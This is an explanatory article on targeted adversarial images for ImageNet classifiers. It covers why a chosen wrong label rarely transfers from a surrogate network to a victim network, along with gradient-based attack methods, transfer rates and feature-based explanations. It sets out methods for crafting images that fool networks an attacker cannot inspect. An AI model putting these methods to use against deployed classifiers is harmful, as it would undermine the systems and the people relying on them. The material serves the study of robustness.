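# Targeted Adversarial Images, Their Poor Transfer Between Networks, and the Use of Surrogate Ensembles

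## What does it mean for an adversarial image to transfer and to keep its target label?

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it while people still see the original content. Such an image often also fools networks that were not used to make it, which researchers call transfer. Transfer is a security problem because an attacker can compute the image on their own network and then use it against one they cannot look inside. Some attackers want any mistake at all, while others want one particular wrong label. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested both aims on large image classifiers in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016). They found that mistakes carried over easily from network to network, but the chosen label almost never did unless they computed the image on several networks together.

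### From pixels to a label

The classifiers discussed here were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories such as "pug" or "viaduct". A network receives a colour photograph as a list of numbers. Inception v3, a Google classifier attacked in several of the studies below, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 268,203 values, each between 0 and 255 in the image file.

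Layer after layer, the network multiplies these values by weights that training has fixed, adds up the products and passes on the result, until the last layer produces 1,000 raw scores, one per label. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of label i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀)).

The probabilities add up to 1, and the network's answer is the most probable label. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a label whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable.

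An attacker needs a measure of how far the network is from giving some label. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of that label's probability. It is about 0.1 for a label with probability 0.9 and 6.9 for a label with probability 0.001. The gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels is a list of 268,203 slopes, one for each pixel value, and a single backward pass through the network yields all of them. Training uses slopes of the same kind to adjust the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture. If gᵢ is the slope for pixel value i and δᵢ a small change to that value, the loss changes by roughly

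g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Raising the values with positive slopes and lowering those with negative slopes therefore makes the label less probable, and the opposite changes make it more probable.

Changes too small to see can alter a network's output because their effects add up across many inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a weighted sum over n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by εmn. With 268,203 inputs, a shift of 1 and an average weight magnitude of only 0.0001, the increase is almost 27. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less because its contributions cancel on average.

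### Any wrong label, or one chosen in advance

Write x for the original image, y for its correct label, x′ for the altered image and f(x) for the label that the network gives. Liu and colleagues assume that f(x) = y, since there is nothing to attack in a picture that the network already gets wrong. An untargeted attack succeeds if

f(x′) ≠ y and d(x, x′) ≤ B,

where d measures the distance between two images and B is the largest distance allowed. In a targeted attack, the attacker first picks a wrong label t, the target label, and the condition becomes

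f(x′) = t and d(x, x′) ≤ B.

An image can meet one condition but not the other, as in this invented example with only three labels. The photograph shows a pug, and the target label is "sea lion". Each cell gives the logit followed by the probability.

| | pug | French bulldog | sea lion | label given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image, network B | 5 → 0.876 | 3 → 0.118 | 0 → 0.006 | pug |
| Altered image, network A | 1 → 0.002 | 2 → 0.007 | 7 → 0.991 | sea lion |
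| Altered image, network B | 3 → 0.245 | 4 → 0.665 | 2 → 0.090 | French bulldog |

On network A the altered image succeeds as both an untargeted and a targeted attack. On network B it succeeds only as an untargeted attack. The alteration made the target label, "sea lion", about fifteen times as probable there, but another wrong label became the most probable.

With 1,000 labels, an untargeted attack is far more likely to succeed by chance than a targeted one. A network that picked labels uniformly at random would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so nearly every untargeted attack on it would count as a success, but it would give the target label only 0.1% of the time. Real networks under attack do not guess like this, but the asymmetry remains because any of the 999 wrong labels counts as untargeted success, while a targeted attack needs one particular label. When Liu and colleagues added Gaussian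 noise to their 100 test images, none of their five networks gave the target label for any image.

Untargeted success can also be trivial. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, point out that an ImageNet classifier may merely mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore targeted the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the original image, usually something quite unlike it. Liu and colleagues hand-picked target labels far in meaning from the correct ones. The choice of target affects how hard the attack is. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked Inception v3 and needed more than twice as much distortion to reach the least likely label as to reach a random one.

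### Surrogate and victim

To compute a network's gradient, an attacker needs white-box access, meaning access to the network's architecture and weights. An attacker with black-box access has neither. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divide black-box attacks by what the attacker can still learn from the network. In a score-based attack, the attacker submits images and sees the network's scores for them. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the labels. A transfer-based attack makes no such queries. The attacker computes the image on a surrogate, a network whose weights they have, and then presents it to the victim, the network they want to fool. If network A in the table above is the surrogate and network B is the victim, the pug picture has transferred, because it fools network B, but it has lost its target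 label.

Liu and colleagues measure the two outcomes separately. For untargeted attacks, they report accuracy, the share of altered images that the victim still labels correctly, so a low figure means the attack works. For targeted attacks, they report the matching rate, the share of altered images that the victim assigns the target label, so a high figure means success.

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) instead sets out a convention that counts only images that already fool the surrogate. Suppose an attack on 100 images reaches the target label on the surrogate for 50 of them, and 10 of those 50 also reach it on the victim, with no other matches. The matching rate is 10%, but the rate under this convention is 20%.

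### One step or many

The cheapest way to compute an adversarial image is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. It uses the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope:

untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss for y)

targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of the loss for t)

Values outside the range 0 to 255 are clipped to the nearest limit. The plus sign raises the loss for the correct label, and the minus sign lowers the loss for the target label. Liu and colleagues also use a variant, the fast gradient method, which scales the gradient's length but keeps its proportions, so pixels with steeper slopes change more.

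A single step relies on slopes that hold at the original image, and they change as the picture does. Iterative methods recompute them along the way. Kurakin and colleagues move each pixel value by 1, take a new gradient, and repeat, after each step pulling back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. For ε = 16 their rule gives 20 steps. Liu and colleagues state the targeted problem as a minimisation instead: find the x′ that makes

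λ · d(x, x′) + (cross-entropy loss for t at x′)

as small as possible, where the constant λ sets how much a large change costs. They solve it with Adam, a standard optimisation routine that adapts the step for each variable to its recent gradients.

Even with white-box access, taking several gradient steps instead of one makes an attack reach its target label much more often. Carlini and Wagner tested the fast gradient sign method on Inception v3, letting it use whatever ε it needed. It produced some wrong label for every image, but a randomly chosen target label for only 2% of them. The iterative version succeeded for 99%. Their own optimisation attack could produce any desired label by changing at most the lowest bit of each pixel value.

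Fitting an image more closely to the surrogate does not by itself help it fool the victim. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) that multi-step attacks transferred somewhat less well than single-step ones. The benchmark of Wang and colleagues shows the same pattern for untargeted images computed on ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier. Images made with the one-step method fooled ResNet-50 itself 49.2% of the time and VGG-16, a network of a different design, 54.6% of the time. With ten steps, they fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time but VGG-16 only 36.5% of the time.

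### How large a change

Two measures of distortion are in common use, and results under one do not translate directly into the other. Liu and colleagues use the root mean square deviation, or RMSD, which is the typical change per pixel value:

RMSD = √( ((x′₁ − x₁)² + … + (x′ₙ − xₙ)²) / n ).

The alternative is to cap the change to any single pixel value, which the literature calls an L-infinity bound. Kurakin and colleagues set the cap at 16 out of 255 or lower, reasoning that people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. A cap of 16 is still the usual setting. Wang and colleagues use it with 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones, on a set of 1,000 images.

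If an attack changes every pixel value by 16, the RMSD and the largest change are both 16. If it changes only a tenth of the values, each by 50, the RMSD is 15.8 but the largest change is 50, well over a cap of 16. The RMSD can never be larger than the largest change. The images that Liu and colleagues computed on one network have an average RMSD of about 23, which would be impossible under a cap of 16. Comparisons of success rates have to allow for the fact that their attacks could change images more than most later ones could.

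### What was known before 2017

The earliest adversarial images were already made to receive a chosen label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a label of their choice. They showed a row of altered photographs, all of which the ImageNet classifier AlexNet labelled "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.7 out of 255.

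Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer separately on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits with ten labels, and counted any wrong label as success. Images made for one classifier produced error rates of 2% to 87% on the others. They also trained networks on separate halves of the data. After they enlarged the changes to a root mean square of 0.1, images made for a network trained on one half fooled a network of the same design trained on the other half 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

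Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that networks often agreed on the wrong label as well. They made adversarial images of digits using a deep network and gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network in 84.6% of cases. They attributed this to similar weights, arguing that classifiers that learn the same task come to resemble the same linear function, so a change that misleads one misleads another in the same direction. The two models agreed on whatever wrong label came up, out of only nine possible, which does not show that an attacker could choose the label.

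Papernot and colleagues used transfer to attack remote services. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), they had MetaMind, an online service, train a digit classifier whose architecture and weights they never saw. They began with 150 digits, had the service label them, trained a surrogate on those labels, and used the surrogate to generate more images for the service to label. The service misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial digits they then made on the surrogate, with changes of up to 0.3 of the full brightness range. The wrong labels fell mostly into a few classes. At a slightly smaller change, 89% of the altered 3s were labelled as 8s, and as the changes grew, most digits of any kind were labelled as 4s or 8s. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) needed only 800 queries to do the same to classifiers hosted by Amazon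 and Google, with misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. In both papers, any wrong label counted as a success.

Carlini and Wagner counted how often the target label itself transferred, but again on MNIST. They trained two networks, each on half of the training images, and required the target label's logit on the surrogate to exceed every other logit by a margin κ. The transfer rate rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% when κ was about 20, a margin that makes the target label about 485 million times as probable as the next most probable label.

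No one had yet measured targeted transfer on ImageNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, working at the same time as Liu and colleagues, found single patterns that fooled several ImageNet networks when added to almost any photograph, but they too examined only untargeted transfer.

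## How often does an image made on one network fool another, and with which label?

To measure transfer on ImageNet, Liu and colleagues downloaded five trained networks. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 share one design and differ in their number of layers, which is given in each name. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet each have their own design, so the researchers could compare transfer between similar networks with transfer between dissimilar ones. Accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, which are not used in training, ranges from 68.3% for VGG-16 to 74.6% for ResNet-152.

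Liu and colleagues randomly selected 100 validation images that all five networks label correctly. They chose the target labels by hand, for example "hamster" for an image of broccoli, "apiary" for a zebra, and "window screen" for a viaduct.

They computed each image on a single surrogate with the Adam optimizer, starting from the original photograph. They set the penalty λ on large changes to zero after finding that Adam stayed near the original without it. The learning rate, which scales Adam's steps, then controlled the distortion. They set the rate to 4 and ran 100 steps, by which time the loss had stopped falling. The images had an average RMSD of about 23.

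For targeted images they minimised the cross-entropy loss for the target label. For untargeted images they minimised

−log(1 − p),

where p is the surrogate's probability for the correct label. This loss rewards the attack for making the correct label improbable and is indifferent to which wrong label takes its place.

### Results on the other networks

In the table below, each row is a surrogate and each column is a network that Liu and colleagues tested. Each cell gives the accuracy on untargeted images, then the matching rate on targeted images, both as percentages of 100 images. Lower accuracy and a higher matching rate mean more successful attacks.

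| Surrogate | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0 / 100 | 13 / 2 | 18 / 1 | 19 / 1 | 11 / 1 |
| ResNet-101 | 19 / 3 | 0 / 100 | 21 / 3 | 21 / 2 | 12 / 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 23 / 4 | 20 / 2 | 0 / 100 | 21 / 1 | 18 / 1 |
| VGG-16 | 22 / 2 | 17 / 1 | 17 / 2 | 0 / 100 | 5 / 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 39 / 1 | 38 / 1 | 34 / 0 | 19 / 1 | 0 / 100 |

Every untargeted image fooled its own surrogate, and most fooled the other networks too. The victim's accuracy ranged from 5% to 39% and averaged 20% over the 20 pairs of different networks. Images computed on GoogLeNet left the other four networks with an average accuracy of 33%, compared with 15% for images computed on VGG-16 or ResNet-152. Transfer between two networks could be much stronger in one direction than in the other. ResNet-152 correctly classified 39% of the images made on GoogLeNet,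 while GoogLeNet correctly classified only 11% of those made on ResNet-152.

Adversarial images did not clearly transfer better between networks with a shared design. ResNet-50 correctly classified 17% of the images made on VGG-16, 18% of those made on ResNet-152 and 21% of those made on ResNet-101.

A network fooled by an untargeted image often still ranks the correct label highly. Liu and colleagues also found that the correct label remained among the victim network's five most probable labels between 15% and 71% of the time.

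Every targeted image received its target label from the surrogate it was made on, but other networks almost never gave that label. No victim gave the target label to more than 4 of the 100 images from any one surrogate. Across all 20 pairs, victims gave the target label in 31 of 2,000 attempts, or 1.6%. Targeted images transferred slightly more often among the three ResNets, with 15 successes in 600 attempts, compared with 16 in 1,400 for all other pairs.

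The two figures in each cell describe different sets of altered images. Liu and colleagues report only matching rates for the targeted images on these networks, so the table does not show how often a targeted image that failed to get its target label was still misclassified.

### Is it only noise?

An RMSD of 23 is large enough that even random noise might make a network misclassify a photograph, so Liu and colleagues tested this by adding 100 random patterns of Gaussian noise to each one. At an RMSD of 23.6, accuracy remained between 67% (GoogLeNet) and 86% (ResNet-101), and no network ever gave the target label.

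Noise therefore explains only a small part of the untargeted result, though its share varies by network. GoogLeNet mislabelled a third of the noisy images, more than any other network, and was also the most easily fooled by images computed on other networks. Some of those images might have fooled it whatever pattern the attack had added.

The direction of the change matters far more, and a single gradient is enough to find a useful direction. The one-step fast gradient method, at about the same RMSD, reduced accuracy on the other networks to 7% to 25%, which is at least as good for the attacker as 100 steps of Adam. The sign version of the method did somewhat worse, with accuracy at 8% to 46%.

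### Attempts to rescue the target label

Extra distortion alone did not make other networks assign the target label more often. Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate until the RMSD of the targeted images reached about 31, roughly the distortion of the images they later computed on several networks at once. The matching rate on other networks stayed between 0% and 5%, with 30 matches in 2,000 attempts, one fewer than before. On the surrogates themselves, the rate fell to between 97% and 99%.

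Match rates were slightly higher when a match meant that the target label appeared anywhere among the victim's five most probable labels. The highest rate was 11% at an RMSD of 23, for images made on ResNet-152 and shown to ResNet-101, and 10% at an RMSD of 31. At an RMSD of 23, the average was 4.4% over all pairs and 8.5% among the ResNets, compared with 0.5% for a network that ranked labels at random. So the alteration pushes some victims towards the target label, particularly victims that resemble the surrogate, but rarely far enough to make it their most probable label.

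One-step attacks rarely produced the target label even on the network used to make the images, so they could not provide a useful test of targeted transfer. With the fast gradient method at an RMSD of about 24, each surrogate gave the target label for only 1 of the 100 images made on it. Larger changes did not help. Liu and colleagues point out that a one-step attack can only move the photograph along a single line through the space of possible images, and few of the 1,000 labels occur on that line.

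Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, saw the same failure on a larger scale when they attacked 18 ImageNet networks with randomly chosen target labels. The one-step sign method reached the target label on the surrogate in fewer than 3% of cases at every setting, and larger steps lowered the rate further. The near-zero rates in the table above have a different cause, because the iterative attack that produced them reached the target label on its surrogate every time.

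### Untargeted transfer needs a large change

Untargeted adversarial images transfer much less often when their distortion is small. When Liu and colleagues reduced the learning rate from 4 to 0.125, the average RMSD fell to between 1.2 and 1.6. Every image still fooled its surrogate, but the other networks classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly, with an average of 92%. The correct label was almost always among their top five predictions.

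Liu and colleagues moved each photograph along VGG-16's gradient until it also fooled ResNet-152. To fool it with every photograph, they had to allow an RMSD of up to about 81, nearly a third of the full brightness range. More distortion did not always help. For one photograph, ResNet-152's answer switched between wrong and right several times as the change grew, before settling on wrong.

Plain attacks transfer less well under the now usual cap of 16. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, ten-step untargeted images made on ResNet-50 fooled Inception v3 17.7% of the time and ViT, a vision transformer, only 7.5% of the time. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, raised these rates to 37.4% and 14.5%. Vision transformers are a newer kind of network that cuts the picture into patches and learns how they relate, whereas all five networks in the 2017 experiments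 are convolutional and slide small filters across the picture. Untargeted transfer is easy between convolutional networks at an RMSD of 23, but it can be considerably harder with a smaller change or a different kind of victim network.

### How much can 100 images establish?

A matching rate estimated from 100 images is imprecise. Two matches give an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 7.0%, no matches give 0% to 3.6%, and four give 1.1% to 9.9%. These intervals overlap too much to rank the surrogates by matching rate. Pooling all 2,000 attempts adds less precision than 2,000 independent attempts would, because the same 100 photographs and target labels recur in every cell, so one unusually easy pairing of photograph and label could account for several matches.

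The gap between untargeted and targeted success rates is much too large for sampling error to explain. In the weakest untargeted result, images made on GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152 in 61 of 100 cases, which gives an interval of about 51% to 71%. The interval for the best targeted result has an upper limit of 10%.

The untargeted figures also depend on which photographs are sampled. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) made adversarial images from 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven networks all classified correctly. They then drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 photographs each. For a given pair of networks, the untargeted transfer rate differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between samples. With samples of 100 photographs, the spread would be about three times as wide.

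About half of their photographs were fragile, meaning that ordinary noise or a change of contrast made at least one network mislabel them. Images made from fragile photographs on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 51% of the time, compared with 15% for the rest. It was also easier to make transferable images from photographs whose second-highest-scoring label was close behind the first. Liu and colleagues used only photographs that all five networks labelled correctly, which probably excluded many of these borderline cases, so their sample may understate how easily images made from a typical photograph transfer.

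Their choice of target labels lowers the attacker's chance of success. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021), a companion analysis, examined the wrong labels that victim networks gave to transferring images. In 71% of cases the label was already among the top five for the unaltered photograph, and 85% of the dog pictures were labelled as another kind of dog. The procedure stopped at the smallest change that fooled the victim network, which favours such near misses. Still, victim networks on their own seldom give a label far in meaning from the photograph. A target label such as a similar breed of dog would presumably have produced more matches, but a transferred target label would then have been harder to tell from an ordinary confusion.

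Matching rates are also low when the target labels are not picked by hand. Su and colleagues chose labels mechanically, taking either a random one or the one to which the network gave the lowest probability. They tested 1,000 photographs on all 306 ordered pairs of their 18 networks. Targeted transfer was again far below untargeted transfer, even though they counted a targeted image as a success if the target label was among the victim's top five. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey with experiments of its own, reports similar results for 1,000 images per attack computed on Inception v3. Most of the targeted attacks it covers transferred to AlexNet, ResNet, DenseNet and VGG less than 0.5% of the time.

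Later results agree less well with the finer comparisons between networks. Su and colleagues found that images from the two VGG networks transferred best, while images from most other networks transferred mainly within their own family. For example, untargeted multi-step images made on one ResNet fooled ResNets of other depths nearly 100% of the time. Liu and colleagues had seen no family advantage, and in their data VGG-16 was no better a surrogate than ResNet-152. The two results are not directly comparable, because Su and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range in the multi-step experiment and used later versions of the ResNets. Liu and colleagues' 2017 data also covered only three designs among five networks, too few to settle how much design matters.

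Repeating the experiments exactly would take some reconstruction, because the code that Liu and colleagues released with their list of images and target labels runs only on GoogLeNet. The low matching rates were also measured with just one attack, 100 steps of Adam on the cross-entropy loss. Later researchers obtained higher rates from a single surrogate by using other losses and optimising for longer.

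## Why is the target label lost between networks?

A network divides the space of possible images into regions with different labels. Networks trained on the same photographs put the boundary of the correct label's region in nearly the same place, but the labels beyond that boundary differ from network to network. Later researchers traced the difference to faint visual patterns that networks learn to use, because different networks use only some of these patterns in the same way.

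### The edge of the correct region

Liu and colleagues mapped these regions around one photograph, of an anemone fish. They altered it along two perpendicular directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction, and recorded the label that each of their five networks gave at every point of the resulting plane. On each network, the correct label filled a patch around the original photograph, and the outlines of the five patches nearly coincided. The patches were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, so a smaller change along the gradient was enough to make the other networks mislabel the photograph too. VGG-16's patch also had a small hole that the others lacked. Only VGG-16 mislabels an image in that hole, which may partly explain why slightly altered images rarely transfer.

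In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that different classifiers' boundaries are also close together across the whole MNIST test set, which is stronger evidence than one plane through one photograph. They moved each digit in a straight line until a classifier's answer changed, and compared the distances at which two classifiers changed their answers. In the direction of an attack on one neural network, that network's boundary lay at an average distance of 1.64 from the digit, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 away from the first. Converted to RMSD, these distances are about 15 and 3. The attack moved the digits by about 46, well past both boundaries. For most pairs of classifiers, the boundaries were also closer to each other than to the digit, both in random directions and toward the nearest digit with another label.

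Tramèr and colleagues then counted how many mutually orthogonal directions led to a wrong answer. For two fully connected networks, they found 44 such directions per digit on the surrogate, 25 of which also fooled the victim. For two convolutional networks, the numbers were 15 and 2. All these experiments counted any wrong label as success, so they explain why untargeted images transfer but do not show where a target label would lie.

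### What lies beyond the edge

On the anemone fish plane, the first wrong label along VGG-16's gradient was "orange" on all three ResNets. A short distance farther out, the labels differed, even among the ResNets.

Few labels appeared on the plane. ResNet-50 gave 9 labels, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 each gave 10, and ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet each gave 21. At least 979 of the 1,000 labels were therefore missing from each network's map, so an attacker confined to this plane could not have reached most target labels, even on VGG-16. This supports Liu and colleagues' explanation of why one-step targeted attacks fail.

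Iterative attacks reach the target label on the surrogate. Since the label is lost on the victim, the targeted image must usually lie outside the victim's region for that label. A map of the surroundings of a targeted image computed on a single network would have shown this directly, but Liu and colleagues' only map for a targeted attack uses an image computed on four networks together.

### How different are the gradients?

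If two networks had similar gradients, a step that raised the probability of a label on one would raise it on the other. Liu and colleagues measured the similarity with the cosine of the angle between two gradients g and h:

cos(g, h) = (g₁h₁ + … + gₙhₙ) / (length of g × length of h).

The cosine of the angle between two networks' gradients is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Averaged over the test images, the cosine was 0.04 for ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, 0.01 for GoogLeNet paired with any ResNet, and between these values for the other pairs. Liu and colleagues called the gradients almost orthogonal and took this as evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' view that transfer comes from similar weights.

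But two directions can be almost orthogonal and still be related, because nearly all pairs of directions are almost orthogonal in a space with so many dimensions. The five networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√n, which is 0.0026 here. The measured values are 4 to 16 times as large. Random cosines are also negative as often as positive, so their average over 100 images would typically be about 0.0003 in size.

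This calculation probably understates how often gradients agree by chance. It assumes that gradients are equally likely to point in any direction, but the gradients of image classifiers have structure. Neighbouring pixels tend to have related slopes, and some parts of a picture matter more than others. If gradients varied over only 2,500 independent directions, the typical chance cosine would be 0.02 for one image and 0.002 for an average over 100. A fairer baseline would compare one network's gradient for one photograph with another network's gradient for a different photograph. Liu and colleagues did not report this comparison, but a small real similarity between the networks' gradients seems likely.

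Even a small similarity between gradients matters when the change to the image is large. If two networks' gradients have a cosine of 0.02 and the slopes stay constant, a step with an RMSD of 23 along the first network's gradient changes the second network's loss as much as a step of 0.46 along the second's own gradient. Random noise with an RMSD of 23 would typically have the effect of a step of only 0.06. Since images with an RMSD of 1.2 to 1.6 always fooled the network they were made on, 0.46 is a substantial part of what an attack needs. The slopes do change over such distances, so this only roughly explains why untargeted transfer takes a large change.

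Other measurements confirm that the cosine at the original image is a poor guide to transfer. *FlyHack* (2026) compares small networks that detect motion, including convolutional networks of the same size trained from different random starting points. Their gradients had an average cosine of −0.08, yet alterations of a fixed size computed on one network fooled another half the time. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) points out that the cosine is a weaker measure for networks trained to resist attacks, because it includes every pixel and such networks barely respond to many of them.

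### Networks share wrong labels, but not the attacker's choice

Networks that misclassify the same image often give it the same wrong label. Liu and colleagues measured this using untargeted images made on VGG-16. Among the images that fooled both networks in a pair, the two gave the same wrong label 13% of the time for GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 and 40% for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, with the other pairs in between. One-step attacks gave similar figures.

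VGG-16 and ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label 23% of the time. If each label had been drawn at random from the 999 wrong ones, they would have agreed 0.1% of the time. Chance agreement is higher than that because both networks produced some labels more often than others. VGG-16 labelled 15% of the images "jigsaw puzzle" and ResNet-50 gave that label to 12%, so both would give it to 1.8% of the images if their labels were otherwise unrelated. Their other common labels add little, so most of the agreement must come from the particular image.

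This agreement is of little use to an attacker who wants a particular label. The next table compares untargeted and targeted attacks on the same surrogate, VGG-16. The first column of figures, calculated from the published percentages, shows how many untargeted images out of 100 received the same wrong label from the victim as from VGG-16. The second shows how many targeted images out of 100 received the target label from the victim.

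| Victim | Untargeted: same wrong label as VGG-16 | Targeted: target label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 15 | 2 |
| ResNet-101 | 15 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 2 |
| GoogLeNet | 16 | 1 |

VGG-16's wrong label carried over to the victim network about ten times as often when the attacker did not choose it in advance. An untargeted attack stops at whichever wrong label becomes most probable as the correct one is suppressed, and the victim often also assigns that label a relatively high probability for the photograph. The hand-picked target labels lacked this advantage.

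### Faint patterns that predict labels

The maps and cosines describe how networks differ but don't explain why they agree on anything beyond the correct label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the agreement comes from the training data. In their view, photographs contain faint patterns that mean nothing to people but help to predict the label. Training rewards a network only for accuracy, so it learns these patterns along with visible ones such as ears and tails. An attacker can then add the faint patterns of another label without changing what people see.

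These patterns are defined for a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is a function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, which means f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust, because a small change to the image can make the feature point to the wrong label.

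To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels looked wrong. They used a ResNet-50 to compute a targeted adversarial image from each training photograph in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, keeping the RMSD of the changes to at most about 2.3. They then relabelled each image with its target label, so that a picture of a cat might be labelled "dog", and trained a new network on the result. If the changes were only quirks of the ResNet-50, the new network should have learned nothing about real dogs.

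A network trained with random target labels classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. In a stricter version, every class received one fixed wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would have learned to give wrong answers, but accuracy was still 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with fixed ones.

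In a targeted attack, an alteration computed on one network can therefore contain real evidence for the target label, which other networks can learn to use. A victim's response depends on how much weight it gives the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the relabelled images from the stricter version. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial images after normal training. The relationship held when they counted only images that received the target label. The test covers only five designs, but it directly tests the explanation on targeted transfer.

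Not every alteration contains such evidence. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who deliberately constructed adversarial images that do not transfer and found that a network could not learn to classify well from them. Some alterations therefore produce the target label only on the surrogate, and a targeted attack on a single network does not avoid them, because they lower its loss just as much as alterations that transfer. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) similarly argues that an attack that relies on a few very fragile features will fail on a network that lacks them.

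### The same mistake or a different one

If two networks share only some features, they should sometimes give the same image different wrong labels. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, counted how often this happens. On three datasets with ten labels each, most images that fooled the victim got the same wrong label from the victim and the surrogate. But even two networks with the same design and initial weights made different mistakes about 20% of the time on one-step targeted images from STL-10, another set of photographs. Larger changes to the images produced more shared mistakes but no fewer different ones.

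Waseda and colleagues made 5,000 targeted CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18 and tested them on a VGG-16. Of these, 414 failed to fool the ResNet-18, 3,910 fooled it but not the VGG-16, 426 got the same wrong label from both networks, and 250 got different wrong labels. Among the images that fooled both networks, 63% got the same wrong label from each, compared with the 11% expected if the VGG-16's wrong labels were random across the nine possibilities. The main obstacle in this experiment was getting the VGG-16 to make any mistake. The ImageNet experiments of Liu and colleagues used much larger changes, with an RMSD of 23 against at most 4.6 here, and a hundred times as many labels.

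The label is lost far more often when there are more labels to choose from. The supplement to *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes a test on photographs of 100 aircraft variants. Among targeted images that fooled the VGG-16, only 6.0% to 9.8% received the same wrong label as on the ResNet-18, depending on the attack. Random choice would give about 1%. The test also differs from CIFAR-10 in that aircraft look much more alike than cats and trucks. As on ImageNet, untargeted images led to the same wrong label much more often than targeted ones. Waseda and colleagues suggest that forcing an image towards one specific label makes the attack rely on features peculiar to the surrogate, but they say the difference between the two kinds of attack is not fully understood.

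They also made images that two networks classify differently, each with a label chosen in advance. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, they picked two random target labels and minimised the sum of two losses, one for the first label on a ResNet-18 and one for the second on a VGG-16. Each network gave its target label in 95.4% of cases. The attack worked 92.0% of the time even on two ResNet-18s that had started training from the same weights. An image that one network assigns to the target label can therefore get a different label from a closely related network.

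Waseda and colleagues then trained new networks on the images made for the ResNet-18 and the VGG-16, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. A new VGG-16 classified 53.9% of ordinary test photographs correctly after training with the ResNet-18's target labels, and 71.0% after training with the VGG-16's. Since both scores were well above chance, the same images must have contained patterns for two labels at once. A new ResNet-18 reached 51.3% with the ResNet-18's labels but only 10.2%, no better than guessing, with the VGG-16's. A failed training run seems the more likely reason for the low score, because a ResNet-18 also scored near chance with one of two label sets made with a pair of near-identical VGG-16s, but reached 63.5% with the other. The low score could also mean that the VGG-16 uses patterns that a ResNet-18 cannot easily learn.

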